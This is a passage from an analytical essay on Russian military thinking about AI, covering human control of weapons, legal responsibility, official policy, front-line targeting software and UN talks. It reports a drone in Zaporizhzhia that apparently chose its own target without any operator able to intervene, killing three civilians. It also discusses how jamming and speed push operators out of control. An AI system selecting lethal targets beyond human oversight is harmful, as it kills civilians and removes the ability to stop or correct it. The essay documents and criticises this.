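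Glukhov's best attempt at a rule is an exception that lets AI act without permission in defence. An incoming missile carries nobody, its path is easy to measure, and everyone in the command post may die if the system waits for permission. But "defence" describes a purpose, which can be interpreted broadly. If a system may shoot down the missile, an officer will ask why it may not hit the launcher before the next one leaves. A robot guarding a trench is defending it when it fires at people who approach, some of whom may want to surrender. Chekinov and Bogdanov predicted in 2015 that the difference between attack and defence would disappear. The exception could stay narrow if the law defined it by the target, such as an uncrewed object already in flight towards a protected place. Glukhov's example fits that definition, but his wording does not require it, and he leaves open whether AI may also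 decide for itself in an offensive.

Operators need time as well as legal protection to use a right to disagree. Suppose that one operator supervises ten robots, the number Unikum can control, and that each robot proposes one target a minute. The operator has six seconds per target to look at the picture, doubt it and find a reason that will satisfy a superior. What happens when the time runs out matters more than the right itself. With a human in the loop, the robot holds its fire unless the operator approves, whereas with a human on the loop, it may kill somebody unless the operator objects. The right is of little use in the second arrangement, even if operators are never prosecuted for using it.

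Officers would also have an incentive to accept the machine's advice even when it is bad. An officer who rejects the advice and loses a platoon will have to explain why, and Glukhov would protect that officer only in circumstances listed beforehand, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. The protection would work better if officers also had to give a reason for accepting a proposal, but that would also take time. A more promising course is for a commander to set the area, the hours and the permitted targets before the robots set out. Glukhov's list of decisions reserved for people could do this, although he does not develop the idea.

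Conditions for stopping an attack work only if the machine can recognise them. Burenok (2021), in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, asked what signs an AI system would use to tell combatants from non-combatants in the same place, and how it would treat people who were sick, shipwrecked or surrendering. He knew of no convincing technical answer. An enemy would also have good reason to learn which gesture makes a robot stop attacking. If soldiers began to fake surrender, commanders would want the robots to ignore the gesture, which would put soldiers who really were surrendering at risk of attack.

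### Who answers for a machine that learns

Glukhov calls responsibility the most important question in regulating robots. He argues that if a program changes itself after delivery, its developer cannot be held responsible for what it later does. The operator cannot fully control a system whose rules of behaviour he does not know. Glukhov mentions changes to compulsory liability insurance, which might compensate a victim but would not establish whether anyone committed a crime.

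Burenok had reached the same point a year earlier and called it "the problem of the judge". After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal could try the people who had given criminal orders. If AI makes the decision, he asks, should the developer stand trial, or the commander, or somebody else? Some specialists would hold the commander responsible, but Burenok doubts that this is right, because the commander cannot control the system, especially if it has "strong" AI, close to the human mind. He sees no obvious solution. Russian lawyers were still discussing the question when Evseev (2025), in *"Beautiful Far Away"?*, reviewed the main approaches to who is responsible for the unlawful use of lethal autonomous weapons.

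Armies could make blame easier to assign by stopping a system from learning before sending it into battle. The version that fought would then be the one they had tested. The developer could answer for the design, the officials who accepted it for the tests, and the commander for where and when it was used. But Burenok wants military AI to keep learning in service, and counts that among the abilities it still lacks. An army that insists on this ability is choosing to make blame harder to assign, and it would at least be fair to hold responsible the people who made that choice.

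Burenok also warns that hackers might insert malicious code, blasts or jamming might make a system malfunction, rogue governments or terrorists might build one with no regard for the law, and soldiers might stop improving their own skills. His evidence that present systems break humanitarian law is weaker. He cites civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, but people flew those drones and decided when to fire. The deaths are a reason to doubt that having a human in the loop is enough to protect civilians, but they are little evidence of what AI would do.

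### When speed comes first

By 2025 Burenok's emphasis had changed. He writes that the cycle of finding a target, giving orders, directing weapons and checking the result has shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that the human plays a "negative role" by slowing it down. He wants fewer people on the battlefield and fewer controlling robotic weapons, with AI analysing the situation and preparing decisions as far as possible. His research priorities include more autonomy, safety, reliability and a smaller role for the operator, but not humanitarian law, which he had discussed at length in his article four years earlier.

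He has not fully reversed his position, because the AI would only prepare decisions and the robot assault units he expects soon would still be under remote control. Even so, an operator who sees only the AI's finished proposal, and whose hesitation counts as a fault, is very similar to the one Glukhov warned about.

Jamming, like speed, is a reason to give robots more autonomy, because a remotely controlled robot is useless if the enemy cuts its radio link. Dulnev and three colleagues proposed in 2020 that onboard AI should protect ground robots from interference, false commands and viruses. They wanted the protection system to do what a crew would do. A robot that can carry on without its operator is useful under heavy jamming, but the operator can't reach it if he changes his mind. A human on the loop may therefore lose control as soon as the jamming starts.

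Other writers put national advantage first. A.V. Kopylov and I.V. Vasiliev in 2021, and A.I. Buravlev and V.M. Vetoshkin in 2024, accept that an AI arms race is risky but, in Puranen and Kukkola's account, consider military AI essential because falling behind would endanger Russia's security and sovereignty. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Buravlev and Vetoshkin also maintain that AI cannot replace the human intellect, which has a moral and ethical side. Considering military AI essential is compatible with this view as long as people still make the moral decisions, but a state that fears falling behind will be tempted to see those decisions as delays.

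Glukhov shares more of this outlook than his proposals suggest. He ends by predicting that whoever wins the race to create AI will gain a critical and perhaps undeniable military advantage, and asks only that the race stay within the law. A government that believed this prediction would be reluctant to accept limits its rivals did not share. Burenok's 2021 article reports that specialists have called for an international agreement, alongside domestic law, to make technical safeguards compulsory. He dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanism behind it. The same criticism applies to Glukhov's lists, which nobody has yet filled in.

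## How do the writings compare with official policy and the war in Ukraine?

Russian officials and most authors in Voennaya Mysl agree that AI should make the armed forces faster and that people should continue to make the decisions. Russian diplomats consider existing law sufficient, but Glukhov does not. Practice in the war in Ukraine has not closely matched the views of either group. The clearest gains in speed have come from fairly simple software that connects drones to artillery. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator reportedly chose its own target in an attack that killed three civilians.

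### Official policy since 2017

The Defence Ministry was planning military robots before AI became a national priority. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024), in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, reports that in 2014 the ministry launched a classified programme for robots in the air, on land and at sea, to run until 2025. Policy on AI then developed in several steps:

- In September 2017 President Putin declared that "whoever leads in AI will rule the world", in the wording Dubow (2026) quotes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*. He was speaking to students and set no military goal.
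- In October 2019 he approved a national strategy for AI up to 2030. Glukhov read it as mainly civilian.
- On 26 July 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. According to CNAS, Russia made it public at the United Nations in March 2023. The ministry also has a department for AI.
- In February 2024 Putin revised the national strategy, which now covers large generative models and the effect of foreign sanctions.
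- Officials have since made AI a priority of the next state armament programme, the long-term plan for buying weapons. In April 2026 Putin called for Russia to develop its own AI for defence and security, according to the state news site Vesti's *Russian Armed Forces Actively Introduce Equipment with AI* (2026).

The 2022 concept is the policy document most relevant to the journal's debate. In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako describes it as internal guidance on human accountability for AI weapons. Glukhov was still asking the state to start writing rules in an article published within weeks of the concept's adoption. Mako interprets the 2019 strategy as supporting the same principle of accountability in both civilian and military uses, a more favorable reading than Glukhov's.

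### Two views of the law

Glukhov described a gap in the law, but Russia said in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that its legislation "fully provides for" the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states approved by consensus in 2019. Both claims can be true, because the principles are general and do not require a person to approve each attack.

The submission also addresses Burenok's "problem of the judge". It makes the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use responsible, and requires that official to know enough about how the weapon works. Developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions. This is clearer than anything in the journal, but it does not settle the case that troubled Burenok and Glukhov, in which a system changes its own program after delivery and the official's knowledge of it may become outdated.

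The official view of an operator's morals is harsher than that of some journal authors. The submission lists an operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the human factors whose harmful effects AI can reduce. Buravlev and Vetoshkin consider the moral side of the human intellect an advantage. Glukhov wants operators to have a right of refusal, and moral doubt is one of the most likely reasons for them to use it.

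### What the leadership said in 2026

Colonel-General Vasily Trushin is a deputy chief of the General Staff and chairs its Military Scientific Committee, so his views carry more weight than those of an ordinary contributor to the journal. In February 2026 he told the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that AI was a breakthrough area for military superiority, according to TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army*. He makes the same argument about speed that appears in the journal, that there is now too much data for a person to control forces at the necessary pace without technical support.

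He gave practical examples: drones that navigate under jamming, ground-based strike systems that detect targets semi-autonomously, artillery that receives data from scattered sensors, and neural networks that analyse video. Yet he concluded that AI is "primarily an operator's assistant, not a decision maker". That position is harder to maintain if, as he argued, officers cannot keep up without AI, because they are then poorly placed to overrule it.

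Defence Minister Andrei Belousov talks more about equipment. On 23 June 2026 he told new graduates of military and security academies that the forces were introducing elements of AI, robots and integrated command systems. He expected the graduates to improve the tactics as well as operate the machines. A few days later he told military journalists that the main uses of AI in drones were navigation and automatic image recognition and target lock-on, as Sputnik's Chinese service reported in *Bringing AI into the Army Is a Defence Ministry Priority* (2026).

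Sputnik Serbia's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be a Key Factor of Military Superiority* (2026) reports Deputy Defence Minister Shcherbinin's November 2026 account of the Svod system. He said Svod is meant to share information and show units the situation, and does not automate command. Any soldier with a suitable device can see the data, but only commanders take decisions and issue orders. The ministry plans to add users and new digital services.

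He also mentioned AI systems for battlefield decision-making, some of which are already in combat trials. In Sputnik's account, he did not name these systems or explain how much of the decision-making they automate, so his assurance about Svod cannot be assumed to apply to all of the ministry's software.

### The software that reached the front

For two decades the ministry worked towards a single automated command system that would connect every sensor, headquarters and weapon, an effort CSIS traces to the early 2000s. The ministry wrote standards for terminology, hardware and data, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command systems. In 2025 A.A. Protasov and co-authors were still discussing such standards in Voennaya Mysl.

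CSIS finds that the obstacles were more organisational than technical. The state institutes in charge were good at missiles and other hardware but not at software. They collected users' requirements on paper questionnaires. Several bodies owned the data, and no one was clearly responsible for it.

Russian forces reportedly used an earlier system for tactical units, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, in the Kavkaz exercise of 2016, and production had begun by 2018. Field reports then described unreliable data links, patchy integration and little resistance to electronic warfare. In August 2025, Belousov announced Svod, the next attempt at such a system, with field trials to begin that autumn. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of earlier projects.

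In the meantime, soldiers found their own tools. They planned routes and marked targets with AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, until a version containing spyware spread among them in early 2025. They streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept using it after the Russian authorities banned it in 2024.

Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs by an unknown developer, came out of this improvisation. A drone operator using Glaz puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once to mark it. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a second soldier's tablet, where Groza calculates the range and aim from stored firing tables. An officer passes these to the gun crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact, and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, the time from detection to impact fell from hours to a few minutes.

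In this sequence, people choose the target and give the order, while the software applies fixed rules. By Burenok's definition, this is automation, not AI. It weakens the argument by Serzhantov and his co-authors that faster command depends on AI, because older methods could still save so much time.

Commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, according to an analysis that CSIS cites. This figure better supports the hopes expressed in the journal for AI in headquarters, because software that handled text well could shorten the work. However, text is the area in which Russian military AI is weakest.

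The ministry changed its priorities because of drones. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned systems forces, has said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. Yet in early 2025 Russian military scholars acknowledged that the forces had no complete system for managing drones and were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, whose Delta system was already in use. Shcherbinin said less directly that Svod and Delta did partly similar work but differed in their data sources, processing speed and access to communications.

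Since 2025 the ministry has stored drone video, flight data and strike results, linked to each operator's personal number, partly to train AI. This partly answers the objection that a neural network learns only what manuals contain. But the records describe drone strikes, so a machine trained on them will learn to find and hit targets much sooner than it learns to plan a battle.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

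On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 died. Meduza (2026), summarising an investigation by the New York Times, sets out why Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators believe that no human chose the final target:

- The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
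- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals.
- Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- Its data had no encryption. The experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they said its code showed which kinds of target it had learnt to recognise.

They used this to reconstruct the attack. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, it selects a target there, such as propane tanks.

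The missing antenna proves only that nobody could intervene after launch, which is also true of many older missiles. The claim that the drone made a choice depends on the code. Investigators had the code and the hardware, so this case is much stronger than Glukhov's about the Kargu-2 in Libya. But their findings come from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians does not appear in their article.

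The Insider reports that Ukraine has documented its first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian drone controlled by AI (*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). Ruberry reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop (*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

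The drone may not have hit the target it selected, because it struck a wall and exploded first, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). If the reconstruction is right, a person also put civilians in danger by sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. On Glukhov's scale, the human was out of the loop for the final choice of target but not for the decision to send the drone.

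The strike came at least five years before the earliest date implied by the two journal articles that put autonomous combat robots 10 to 15 years away. Finding propane tanks at a known address is far easier than what such a robot would have to do, so the strike does not refute the articles. But their reasoning leaves a gap, because an army can remove the operator long before a machine can tell a combatant from a civilian.

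Jamming is the obvious reason to make drones autonomous, as Dulnev's group would have expected, but a fibre-optic cable also protects against it. Mako describes Russian drones that trail such a cable, so the operator can see the target and break off the attack until the end. Meduza notes that both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator had already picked. Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

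The drone also departs from Putin's wish for Russian-made AI because it uses an Nvidia computer. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. CSIS also finds that Russian developers are adapting American, Chinese and European models for military use.

### Russia in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Russia has opposed binding rules throughout. It rejected both a treaty and a moratorium (Russian Federation, 2021) and later maintained that existing law applied fully and needed no adapting (Russian Federation, 2024). CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities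 were "somewhat different".

Russia has also voted against milder resolutions. In a UN General Assembly committee, Russia and the United States opposed one on military AI that passed by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They also opposed one on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Russian military writers are interested in this subject and expect AI to affect nuclear command and early warning.

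In a working paper of June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) named speed as a main advantage of AI, called talk of bans premature and said each state should choose its own forms of human control. It said control could be indirect, through limits on the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, or through testing, operator training and factory quality checks. Russia also rejected "reliability" as too subjective a concept for the talks, but listed greater reliability as a method of control.

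By this definition, the Zaporizhzhia drone could count as under human control, because somebody chose the place and the drone's training limited what it would attack. But Russia's 2025 submission, which the 2026 paper cites for its basic principles, is stricter. It requires that a human operator or higher control system be able to intervene and change how the weapon operates, including by switching it off. Nobody could do that to a drone without an antenna, so if the Ukrainian findings are correct, Russia used a weapon that did not meet the requirement in its own submission.

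Mako argues that the war discredits Russia's claim that AI weapons protect civilians. He cites 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, a 120 percent rise in casualties in one year, and deliberate attacks on civilians by Russian operators. But he also writes that people still made the final decisions, so the figures are weak evidence about AI, as are the American drone strikes that Burenok cited.

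At a meeting of experts that ended on 4 September 2026, Russia and the United States had passages on human control over AI decisions removed from the text, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Lenta.ru (2026). Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that people, commanders and the state remained responsible whatever the technology. However, a commander can be responsible for an attack without having had enough control to stop it.

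The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that most of the 128 member states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel argued that humanitarian law was enough. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

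*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The final text uses "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold supports a treaty and calls the result a failure, but the changes in wording fit what Russia had asked for in its own papers. Glukhov's list of weapons that must never have AI conflicts with that position.

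### Does theory guide procurement?

McDermott holds that Russian theory shapes what the armed forces buy. CNAS partly agrees, finding that a widespread belief that AI would dominate future wars drove the military to invest. The best evidence for this view is the single automated command system, which theorists described and the ministry pursued for twenty years. But front-line units still depended on volunteers' software and commercial apps, which suggests that the theorists' influence had limited practical value.

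Puranen and Kukkola's doubts fit the war better. *Russia's Way of War* (2025), a report by the Stockholm centre SCEEUS, finds that the fighting in Ukraine differs greatly from the "future war" that planners imagined after watching American campaigns against weaker opponents. Chekinov and Bogdanov based their 2013 forecast on those campaigns. A 2025 policy brief by the Brussels centre CSDS adds that Russia adopted Western ideas such as network-centric warfare without properly absorbing them.

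Influence has also run in the opposite direction. Glaz/Groza started outside the ministry, proved useful at the front, and then entered the curriculum of the Mikhailovskaya Military Artillery Academy. In 2025, after three years of drone warfare, Burenok called for fewer people to be involved in controlling robots. Much of the journal's writing on AI dates from 2020 or later, so it cannot have inspired the robot programme of 2014.

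Combat does not always change theory. In a study of the lessons Russia has drawn from Ukraine, CNA (2025) found that writers on air power had identified many failings of the Aerospace Forces but proposed no fundamental change in strategy or doctrine. They recommended a larger force with more advanced technology.
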